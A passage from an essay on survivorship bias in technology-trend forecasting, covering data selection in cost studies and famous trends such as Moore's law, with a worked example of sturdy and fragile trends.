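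Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with at least ten years of data on both costs and production, which excludes products that companies abandoned early. The errors in both studies are therefore probably smaller than those of a forecaster who had to cover every technology that looked promising at the time.

The selection is stronger among famous trends. Moore's law became famous because chips kept improving for decades, and few people remember the trends from 1965 that stopped in 1970. A few failed forecasts, such as von Foerster's date for an infinite population, are famous because their claims were spectacular. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is also selective, since its list leaves out growth forecasts that overshot.

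Suppose that half of all trends are sturdy, with a 20 percent chance of breaking in any decade, and half are fragile, with an 80 percent chance. A new trend then has a 50 percent chance of breaking in its first decade. After thirty years, about a quarter of the trends survive. Nearly all of these are sturdy, so their average chance of breaking in the next decade is only 21 percent. Someone who judged a new trend by the survivors' record would put its risk of breaking in the first decade at about 21 percent instead of 50.
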